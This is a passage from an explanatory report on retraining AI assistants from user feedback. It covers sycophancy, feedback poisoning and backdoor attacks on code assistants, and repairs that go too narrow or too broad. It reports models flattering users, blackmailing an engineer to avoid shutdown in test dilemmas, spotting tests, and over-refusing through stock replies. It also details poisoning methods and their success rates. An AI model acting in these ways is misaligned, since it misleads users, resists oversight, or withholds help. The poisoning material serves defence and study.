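Preference tuning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Every model's score before that stage was at least 92% of its score afterwards. OLMo 3's largest rise on the Perez test after pre-training was 11.7 points. It came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, so human preferences can't have been the direct cause.

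Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning and preference-tuning examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Counting examples is only a rough guide to influence, though, because preference tuning trains on the difference between two answers. In all three model families, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones.

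Human preferences may also have entered through the fine-tuning data, because larger models that had undergone preference tuning wrote a sizeable part of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They have strong evidence that the preference stage added little sycophancy to these three models, but weaker evidence that human preferences had little to do with the models' sycophancy.

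A month earlier, Huang and Cai (2026) had studied 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly just reached, such as "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then disagreed, asked whether the model was sure, or made a neutral remark. The neutral remark served as a control, because models sometimes change their verdict without pressure.

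In most lineages, the models already yielded to pressure before fine-tuning began. During OLMo 3's pre-training, the model at first abandoned its verdict 24 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. The difference grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers added instruction-style data. In another model, Apertus, the main increase came with fine-tuning. Later stages raised the average in some lineages and lowered it in others.

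The two studies agree up to this point, but Huang and Cai also asked which stories made a model yield most, and found that this pattern formed mainly after pre-training. They predicted the final model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from the checkpoint after preference tuning removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained differently from the same starting point removed only 19%. The 85% is partly due to that checkpoint coming late in training and including the effects of earlier fine-tuning, but the contrast suggests that each model's own later training determines which stories make it yield.

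A stable average can therefore hide a change in which questions a model answers badly, or which people it treats badly. That is also why the therapy model's test scores stayed the same. Yang and colleagues' results don't conflict with the Williams and Carroll experiments, because the open models went through preference tuning on pairs of answers, while the experiments rewarded the model over many rounds for pleasing particular users. A model that is already sycophantic may also learn to game feedback more easily. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a reward for agreement has much more effect on a model that already agrees 20% of the time than on one that almost never does.

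Whether fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic also depends on what counts as sycophancy. Fine-tuning lowered OLMo 3's score on SycEval by 18 points and raised its score on ELEPHANT by 31. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five approaches to measuring sycophancy in earlier research. None of the studies they reviewed tested whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. They recommend calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" when a study hasn't tested this.

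### Public preference data and live ratings

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human judgements in three public datasets, without training a model on them. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if the request were their own. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a public website, usually between answers from two different models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and was built to capture diverse values. A language model graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its grades matched human ones in about 92% of the examples used to check it.

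| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often overall, and many of the positive gaps appeared where the user was right. This counts against the view that human judges reward flattery everywhere. But even a weak preference can matter, because repeated training can amplify it and a model might learn to agree in general from examples in which agreement was correct. The preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, shown in the last column, varied greatly by source. It was by far the largest in Chatbot Arena, the only one of the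 three sources in which people judged answers to their own questions on an open website.

Thumbs ratings in a product differ from all three datasets. The user normally sees only one answer, so they can't compare a flattering reply with an honest one. Only some users choose to rate, and the assistant may know a lot about them from earlier conversations. These differences could make live ratings favour flattery more than the public comparisons do, but the datasets can't show by how much.

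Sharma and colleagues found such a difference between live user ratings and a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used the model to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful dependence or false beliefs. This did not clearly raise or lower the rate of harmful answers, although users' thumbs ratings had favoured conversations with these risks. We can therefore infer little about raw thumbs data from a reassuring result based on carefully collected preferences.

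A company can check its own ratings by grading a sample as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, with experts judging the claims that a model can't. If users give more thumbs-up to agreement with false claims than to corrections, those ratings don't belong in the training set. Reviewers can still use them to find false claims that the assistant endorses and no user complained about.

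## Deliberate poisoning through feedback

Ratings can teach a model to flatter or manipulate people without anyone intending it, but some people may also give false feedback on purpose to change how a model trained on it behaves. This is called feedback poisoning. For instance, a criminal might want a coding assistant to write programs that are easy to break into, or a trader might want a chatbot to repeat a false rumour about a company.

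A single poisoned rating can look identical to an honest one, so the two can be told apart only by examining many ratings. Careless ratings follow no pattern, and sincere mistakes, like the 46 approvals of the answer about the wrong medicine, affect only the questions that people happen to ask. A poisoner chooses the question, the answer to promote and the number of ratings, and can change tactics if a filter blocks them. The trolls simulated in SafetyMix also lied on purpose, but most of them mislabelled whatever they were shown, without aiming for a particular change.

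Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, was an early warning. Within hours it was repeating users' racist and political remarks and producing its own. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the company blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", and apologised the next day. That statement doesn't mention ratings or retraining, so this clear case of coordinated abuse may not have been feedback poisoning.

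Attackers have also targeted classifiers, such as spam filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) lists two kinds of poisoning seen in real use. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to move the line between what the classifier accepts and rejects. In feedback weaponization, they abuse the feedback mechanism.

### What an ordinary user can change

Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker can write training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how a user might poison a model by rating its answers, even though the model decides what those answers say. The attacker has an ordinary account and controls only the prompts and the ratings. The company later trains on these ratings together with everyone else's. The attack succeeds if the new model gives the answer the attacker wanted when other people ask a plain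 question.

An attacker can reward a false statement only if the model makes it. Hillel and colleagues used prompts that supplied both a true and a false statement and led the model to give one or the other unpredictably. The attacker approves the false statement when it appears and disapproves of the true one. The output has to vary because approval would change little if the model already gave the false statement every time it saw such a prompt. The prompts also worked on GPT-5, a far stronger model than the ones the researchers trained, and drew the false statement in 43% of trials.

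In the main experiment, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. They had poisoned 200 of these to promote the false claim that an invented animal exists, and had taken the rest from a public dataset. The model chose this claim in 5% of two-option questions before training and in 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also contained the question that other people would ask. Its score on a test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a company that checked only overall ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

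The false claim rarely carried over to open questions, where the model has to write its own answer. In datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned before. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its open answers were poisoned. Two-option questions are an easier target because the model only has to rate the false option slightly more likely than the true one. Similarly, with false financial news, the model chose the false option in 81% of two-option questions, but the claims didn't spread to open answers at ordinary volumes.

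The attacker did spread insecure code, by rewarding programs that fetch financial data without verifying the server's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. After training on the same number of poisoned examples as in the main experiment, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of two-option questions and wrote it in 60% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this was easier than making the model believe in a new animal, which means overriding what it knows, because the model could already write both versions and only had to change which one it preferred.

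Preference tuning can teach false facts if an attacker can put answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. In a separate test, the researchers added false answers to plain questions this way, and the model then gave the false claim in 93% of open answers. Preventing ordinary users from adding their own answers therefore protects against false facts, but much less against bad habits that the model could already produce.

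The training method also made a difference. With DPO, which learns from pairs, Hillel and colleagues report figures of 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but the DPO effects are much smaller. The trained models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't test the safeguards of commercial products. The experiments show that someone can plant a specific fault using ratings alone, but they don't show that anyone could do this to a leading assistant today.

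### Attacks on code assistants

Many code assistants let users edit a suggestion and then learn from the edited version. An edit gives the company a correction, which a thumbs-down does not, but it also lets an attacker write part of the training data. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) tested two such attacks on systems they had built.

The first system was a copy of Jigsaw, an assistant that stores users' corrections and shows the most relevant ones to the model as examples. The researchers submitted 94 corrections with malicious text added, and the system accepted 88. They then entered 340 ordinary requests. Depending on the attack and the search method, between 0.6% and 8.8% of the answers did what the attacker wanted, such as including a link to a malicious website. This happened without any retraining, so a bad correction in a knowledge store can do harm as soon as the system retrieves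 it. However, the company can delete a stored correction more easily than something a model has learned.

The second attack planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a line of code. The target was a code-completion model with 350 million parameters, trained in stages on batches of simulated user corrections. Nine malicious samples in a batch of 85,082 were enough for the attack to work. When the trigger appeared, the model produced the attacker's code 21% to 69% of the time, depending on the backdoor. One backdoor made the model write code that used an outdated security protocol, and another made it write code that installed a malicious library whose name differed from the real one's by one letter.

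These small backdoors disappeared within two rounds of training on clean data, but when 1% of the first batch was malicious, two of the three backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time after four clean rounds. Attackers could also restore a backdoor by poisoning a later batch.

Sun and colleagues describe how attackers can discover a system's filtering rules. The attackers submit several groups of harmless samples, with each group breaking a different possible rule, and see which groups affect the next version of the model. Frequent retraining makes this faster. If a company releases a new version every few hours, as Cursor has done, an attacker can learn within a day which samples pass the filter.

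### Why honest feedback may not dilute the attack

A large company might expect honest users to outnumber any attacker. This protects the model only if the attacker needs a certain share of the data. A simple calculation shows why the number of poisoned examples may matter more. Suppose that P of N training examples are poisoned, and that the model is updated once for every batch of B examples. On average, the poisoned examples supply a fraction P/N of each update. One pass through the data takes N/B updates, so their total contribution is:

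(P/N) × (N/B) = P/B

The size of the dataset cancels out because adding honest examples weakens the poison in each update but also adds updates. The calculation assumes that all updates have the same step size and that honest examples move the model neither toward nor away from the attacker's goal.

The second assumption is often reasonable, because most honest feedback concerns other subjects. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is probably why success in their experiments depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose false financial news in 73% of two-option questions, compared with 34% without poisoning.

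Honest ratings of the same question should dilute an attacker's, but many questions get few. An attacker who submitted 100 ratings would have almost no effect on a question that a million people had rated. In the hydralazine example, fifty people rated the answer in a month, so the attacker's ratings would outnumber theirs two to one.

Larger experiments support the calculation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

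Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. But their attacker wrote the poisoned text, which someone who only rates answers can't do. They also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that normally follows. Further training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors.

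*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), however, cites a 2023 study in which attackers poisoned human preference data to create a trigger that would make the model comply with any harmful request. The attack failed when they controlled less than about 5% of the data. That experiment resembles a feedback pipeline more closely than training on web documents does, and 5% of a large company's ratings would be a huge number. But narrow changes, such as one insecure coding habit, may need far fewer examples than a trigger that works for every request.

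Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even strengthen an attack. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

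Their explanation is that the poisoned lists leave the cause unclear. The task of continuing a list and the name Michael always appear together, and training attributes the German habit mainly to the task, which ordinary questions don't involve. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't lead to German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model, where L is the share of the habit that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger:

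L = 1 / [1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)]

The number of poisoned examples is p, the number of clean ones is n, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

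The effect requires a trigger that the clean data lack, and Clarke and colleagues demonstrated it mostly on small language models, without using ratings. It may not occur in ordinary feedback. But because of this effect, a company can't establish that a batch is safe by training a model on that batch alone. Reading the examples isn't a sure test either, because *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

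### Defences

Sun and colleagues tested three existing methods for finding poisoned training data. One sorts the examples into two clusters according to the model's internal activity and treats one cluster as suspect. Another scores each example by how unusual that activity is. The third looks for words to which the model gives a low probability in their context. The researchers tried each method on two backdoors and two kinds of malicious correction, with 1% of the data malicious. This was the highest share in their experiments and therefore the easiest to detect.

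| Method | Malicious material flagged | Honest material flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 4–44% | 5–45% |
| Unusual activity | 2–3% | 2% |
| Surprising words | 18–55% | 46% |

Each method flagged honest material about as often as malicious material, or more often, so deleting data at random would have worked almost as well. The methods flag examples that stand out, and a careful attacker makes the poisoned ones look ordinary.

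A company could instead limit how many ratings from each account enter the training set. If an attack needs 100 ratings and each account may contribute five, the attacker needs 20 accounts. These cost almost nothing on a free service. At $100 a year each, the price Sun and colleagues give for GitHub Copilot, they would cost $2,000, and the attacker could sell them afterwards. A limit makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It should apply only to training, because a limit on warnings would stop a pharmacist who keeps finding real errors from reporting them all. Neither Sun's team nor Hillel's tested account limits.

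Ignoring ratings on prompts that dictate the answer would block the attack by Hillel and colleagues more directly. Software can check whether most of an answer already appears in the prompt. This rule would also discard honest ratings of proofreading and other tasks where the answer should resemble the prompt, so the company might apply it only to factual claims and code. Attackers could respond by paraphrasing the text or spreading it over several messages. They could also wait for faults that the model produces unprompted, such as the insecure code it occasionally writes, and approve them each time. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences, so it is unclear how much this rule would help.

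Ju and colleagues tested per-user filters, but mostly against trolls who lied in most of their ratings. A patient attacker can rate honestly on every subject except the one being targeted. The soft per-user score might still reject the one false rating, but only for the same reason it rejected the pharmacist's report. The filter can't distinguish an expert who has found an error from an attacker trying to create one, because both have good records and contradict the model on one point. Lowering the threshold would admit them both, but a reviewer with a drug reference can tell them apart in minutes.

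Sun and colleagues propose judging feedback by how trustworthy its source is. A company would collect feedback from verified users and train a model on it to recognise feedback that looks different. They didn't test this, and they note that attackers could buy or borrow trusted accounts. A company could also look for groups of accounts that rate the same unusual prompt within a short time. But honest complaints can also arrive in waves, as they did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A sudden cluster is therefore a good reason to keep the ratings out of training until someone has looked at them, but the complaint should still be taken seriously.

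The company can also train one model with a suspicious batch and another without it, then compare their answers. The poisoning experiments all rely on such comparisons, but the researchers knew which fault to look for, and a company would not. General tests are unlikely to reveal it, since the poisoned models did as well on them as before. The batch itself is a better source of questions. If many ratings concern one medicine or one programming task, testers can ask both models plain questions about it. They should also repeat the questions with any name or phrase that is unusually common in the batch, in case it is a trigger. Both models must also be trained on the rest of the data, because the German habit in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues appeared only when the model was trained on the mixture.

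Retraining a large model for every suspicious batch takes a lot of compute. Training data attribution can estimate with less compute how a model would change if developers added or removed particular examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used it to study models that became broadly misaligned after training on harmful data. One selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced misaligned behaviour up to 60% of the time, while another of the same size produced it only 20% of the time. Removing a random sample of a batch could therefore miss the examples that cause most of the misalignment. The study didn't involve user feedback, so whether the method can find poisoned ratings is still an open question.

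Once a company finds an attack, it needs to remove the attacker's other ratings and retrain from a version of the model that wasn't trained on them. It can do this only if its records show which ratings came from the same account. A company that removes the link to the user's identity, as Anthropic does, could give each account a random label stored separately from names and email addresses. This would preserve most of the privacy and still let engineers delete everything one attacker had sent.

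## What retraining on sincere reports can still break

Retraining can go wrong even if every report is honest and correct. A report describes one failure, but training on it changes a model that answers millions of other questions. Retraining may fix too little or change too much. Either mistake can be hard to see, because a company that trains on its reports can no longer use them to test whether the fault is gone.

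### Repairs that are too narrow

The company wants the assistant to learn to tell apart medicines with similar names. Training on the pharmacist's corrected answer might instead teach it only that hydralazine lowers blood pressure, or teach it to avoid all questions about skipping doses. The example fits all three lessons equally well.

Suppose the assistant confuses 40 pairs of drug names, and people ask a thousand questions a month about each pair. A repair that covers only hydralazine and hydroxyzine resolves the pharmacist's complaint but reduces wrong answers only from 40,000 to 39,000 a month. Someone who asks about chlorpropamide, a diabetes medicine, may still get an answer about chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic.

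Anthropic met this problem while correcting harmful behaviour rather than factual errors. Its researchers had found that models from across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 out of this behaviour, which it showed in 22% of their tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar dilemma and behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

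A much smaller set of examples, 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, then produced the same improvement. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on close copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result in one such audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that Anthropic trained on close copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

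The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude wrote the answers, then revised each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

None of this training data came from user reports, and an explanation of principles can't supply a missing fact about chlorpropamide. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safety rules. The hydralazine error falls somewhere in between. A company could train on many pairs of medicines with similar names, including pairs nobody has reported, with answers that explain which medicine the name refers to and which other name people confuse it with.

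How far a correction generalizes also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. Corrections that worked on one version of an assistant may therefore teach the next version something else.

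Narrow repair remains a problem at the most advanced laboratories. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reported a more encouraging result. Claude worked on ten categories of failure, one at a time, by searching the literature, proposing methods and training models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved the chosen benchmarks without degrading the models' capabilities. This is compatible with Lindsey's account, because Claude was trying to improve those particular benchmarks, and good scores on them don't show how a model will behave elsewhere.

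### Repairs that are too broad

The BlenderBot project is a clear example of over-correction. Xu and colleagues wanted the chatbot to avoid unsafe replies without relying on a separate program to block them. They took conversations in which the bot had said something unsafe and replaced its reply with a stock one, in which the bot said that the subject seemed sensitive and suggested talking about something else. Then they trained the 3-billion-parameter version to give the stock reply.

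The table shows the results. The reward model judged quality, and the updated safety classifier judged safety.

| Training | Replies judged good | Safe in ordinary conversations | Safe in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| Trained on replies labelled good or bad | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| Added one stock reply | 39.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
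| Added varied stock replies instead | 87.7% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Added varied stock replies and counterexamples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

The single stock reply almost eliminated unsafe answers, but the bot also used it in conversations where nothing was wrong. A bot that always changed the subject would pass a safety test. Ordinary conversations also got worse, even though about 98% of the replies in them had already been safe.

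Xu and colleagues think the stock reply appeared so often in the training data that the model didn't learn to associate it with particular subjects. They therefore wrote several templates and inserted a topic from the user's last message, so that the reply named the subject the model was declining to discuss. This accounted for most of the recovery. They also made counterexamples by pairing harmless conversations with the stock reply, and trained the model to avoid it there.

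In the second row of the table, training on good and bad replies raised overall quality but made the bot slightly less safe with hostile users. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model's labels reflected many things besides safety, and that some of the replies it labelled good may have been unsafe. The whole experiment used a small model, and programs did all the judging. Modern assistants are much better at telling sensitive subjects from harmless ones, but they can still over-correct. For example, the corrected labels that trained Peng and colleagues' reward model to favour justified refusals also made it more likely to favour unjustified ones.

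In the hydralazine case, an over-corrected model might answer every question about a medicine with advice to consult a pharmacist. This would prevent the false claim that hydralazine relieves itching, but a patient who only wanted to know what the tablet was for would get no help. The training set should therefore include ordinary questions about hydralazine with direct answers, as well as the questions about missed doses.

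Over-correction also changes which complaints arrive, because patients notice immediately when the assistant won't answer. A company might go from receiving one report a month about a dangerous error to receiving hundreds about unhelpfulness. If it sets priorities by the number of complaints, it could then undo the repair and bring back the error.

### Keeping some reports as tests

If a company trains the assistant on a report and then asks it the same question, a correct answer shows only that the assistant learned that example. To test whether the wider fault is gone, the company needs reports it has kept out of training. The original question is still useful as a regression test, because later training could make the assistant forget the correction.

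A company might have 100 confirmed reports of confused medicine names, five for each of 20 pairs, and want to train on 80 and test on 20. If it chooses the 20 at random, each test report has a 99.9% chance of sharing its pair with at least one training report. A model that had only memorised the reported pairs would pass nearly every test and still confuse all the pairs that nobody had reported.

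The company should instead divide the reports by pair, training on all 80 reports about 16 of the pairs and testing on all 20 reports about the other four. A model that had only memorised the 16 training pairs would now fail the test.

A reviewer should group the reports by the mistake the assistant made, because software that groups them by similar wording could sort them wrongly. "What does hydralazine do?" and "Can I skip my Apresoline?" look different but belong together, because Apresoline is a brand name for hydralazine. "What does chlorpropamide do?" looks like the first question but tests knowledge of another medicine, so it belongs in a separate group. Reports that one person sent about the same conversation also belong together.

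The 20 test questions are closer to four independent tests than to 20, because five questions about the same pair mostly test the same knowledge. A model that still confused 53% of all pairs would have a 5% chance of getting four randomly chosen pairs right. With ten pairs held out, a model that confused 26% would have the same chance of getting them all right, but only ten pairs would remain for training. Testers can avoid this trade-off by writing questions about pairs that no user has reported. With 59 such pairs, a model would have a 5% chance of getting them all right if it confused just under 5% of pairs.

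Holding reports back from training also means that users may keep getting dangerous answers about the four test pairs. The company can protect them in the meantime by making the assistant look up medicine names, as long as it turns the lookup off during the test. Once the test has measured how well the repair extends to pairs left out of training, the company can train on those four pairs too and write new test questions for the next version.

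A held-out report can still end up in training if the same conversation is among the thumbs ratings used to train the reward model, or if a contractor has written an improved answer to it for training. Engineers therefore have to exclude the conversation and its near-duplicates from every training set. Repeated use also makes a test less reliable. If developers try 30 versions and release the one with the best score, they have fitted the model to the test even though they never trained on it.

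Kutasov and colleagues regard this loss as a separate risk. Training on cases like the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without substantially reducing misbehaviour in general, which made the remaining problem harder to detect. A test can also fail because the model recognises it. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with that awareness, its rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic had trained this model on dilemmas resembling some of its tests, but it is unclear whether that training helped the model recognise them.

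### Repeated rounds

When a company retrains regularly, each new version of the model affects the reports used to train the next one, because it changes who keeps using the product, what they ask and which answers they can rate. People who dislike the changes may leave, and the next round of training then gives more weight to the people who stayed.

A hypothetical assistant has 1,000 users, including 200 specialists who want short, precise answers. Training on everyone's ratings makes the answers longer and chattier. Each month, 30% of the remaining specialists and 5% of the remaining other users leave. After six months, specialists have fallen from 20% of users to about 4%. If 10% of specialists and 1% of other users complain each month, the overall complaint rate falls from 2.8% to 1.3%. Every complaint was sincere, but the lower rate makes the product look better even though nothing has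 improved for the people who were complaining.

The audience can also change for reasons unrelated to training. Before BlenderBot 3's public launch, Meta tried it on visitors attracted by a small advertising campaign. Their conversations were much less hostile than those after the launch and touched much less on divisive politics or Meta itself. News reports and social media posts about the launch then drew many people who wanted to discuss those subjects. Xu and colleagues also found that giving the bot a friendly face could encourage friendly conversations. When a company compares reports on two versions, the reports may therefore come from different kinds of users.

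Evidence on whether errors compound over several rounds is mixed. Kongsilp's customer-service agents got worse when they trained each night on customers' mistaken approval, but improved when they trained only on verified successes. BlenderBot improved in each of three rounds, but the researchers reused conversations from the original release and had the reward model label the bot's new replies. People also corrected some of the reward model's errors. No new users arrived between rounds, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when people leave or change their questions.

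These cases suggest that repeated training is safer when something outside the loop checks the labels, such as a database, a reviewer or newly hired annotators. But these checks don't show which users have left. A live test comparing the new version with the old one also misses users whom earlier versions drove away, because it includes only current users. A company could ask departing users why they are leaving, and test every version on the same specialist questions.

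### Private conversations in the training data

Reports can also expose the people who send them. A patient who clicks thumbs-down on the hydralazine answer may have mentioned a diagnosis, an employer and a sick child earlier in the conversation. The company usually collects the whole exchange, even though the complaint concerns one sentence. It may need the context to reproduce the fault, but it rarely needs details like the child's name.

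Sending feedback can override a user's choice not to let a company train on their conversations, though many users believe they have already settled the matter. When Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, for example, consumer users had to accept or decline training by September 28 to continue using Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Yet Anthropic reserves the right to train on feedback without making an exception for users who have turned training off. OpenAI says explicitly that feedback can override the user's choice. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* promises not to train on future chats when the "Keep activity" setting is off, unless the user sends feedback.

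The table compares the companies' rules for consumer products, as of August 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic and October 2026 for Google.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company train on feedback from someone who has opted out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What it collects with the feedback | The entire conversation | The entire conversation, including style settings | The last 24 hours of chats |
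| Files and data from connected services | Not specified | Only if copied into the conversation | Included if they are part of those chats |
| Protection of identity | Reduces personal information in training data | Removes the link to the user's ID before use | Disconnects reviewed feedback from the account |
| How long it keeps the feedback | No period given in its article on training | Five years | Up to three years |

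Google's rule is the broadest in one respect, because a complaint about one answer can include other chats from the same day and data from connected apps. With "Keep activity" off, Google normally saves chats for 72 hours, but once someone sends feedback and a reviewer reads it, the company may keep the associated conversations for up to three years.

Removing an email address doesn't make a conversation anonymous if the user described their illness and their small town. Deletion has limits too. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that turning off training stops future use of a user's chats, but the data remain in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

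Similar rules apply where users may not expect them. OpenAI may use conversations with its support staff to improve its models if the user has left training on, so a detailed complaint like Allan Brooks's could become training data. An employee who rates a response at work may release the employer's information. Anthropic may train on conversations that business customers rate. On OpenAI's developer platform, if an organisation has enabled feedback sharing, a user who gives a thumbs-down in the testing area can choose to send the conversation so far, including uploaded files.

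A product could ask for two separate permissions, one to investigate the fault and another to train on the conversation. Investigators need the details, but the conversation may be seen by only a few people for a few weeks, while training can put the text into a model that the company can't easily change afterwards. Companies that combine the permissions probably lose some of their most valuable reports, because people with serious medical or psychological complaints often have the most private conversations. A user who is willing to let a reviewer read such a conversation may not report the fault if the same click adds the conversation to a training set.

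### Fixing a fault without retraining the assistant

Companies can fix many reported faults without training on the reports. If an update introduced the fault, the company can roll back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. Rolling back also removes the update's improvements and restores the older version's faults. It wouldn't fix the hydralazine error if earlier versions had also confused the names.

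Changing the assistant's instructions, for example to make it look up medicine names, is nearly as quick and just as easy to reverse. But an instruction applies to every conversation, so it can have side effects. Anthropic's instruction to give shorter answers, for instance, made Claude Code worse at programming. Engineers should test a new instruction on ordinary questions as well as on the reported one.

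A safety classifier can catch a bad reply after the assistant has written it. Retraining the classifier on confirmed reports leaves the assistant unchanged. If the new classifier blocks too many good replies, engineers can see how often it intervenes and restore the old one without changing anything else.

Adding a test doesn't fix the model, but it can stop the company from releasing the next version with the same error. A reviewer can write the test from scratch, as a question from an invented patient who wants to skip a dose of hydralazine. The company then doesn't need to keep the conversation that revealed the error, and it can learn from a user who never agreed to have their conversations used for training.
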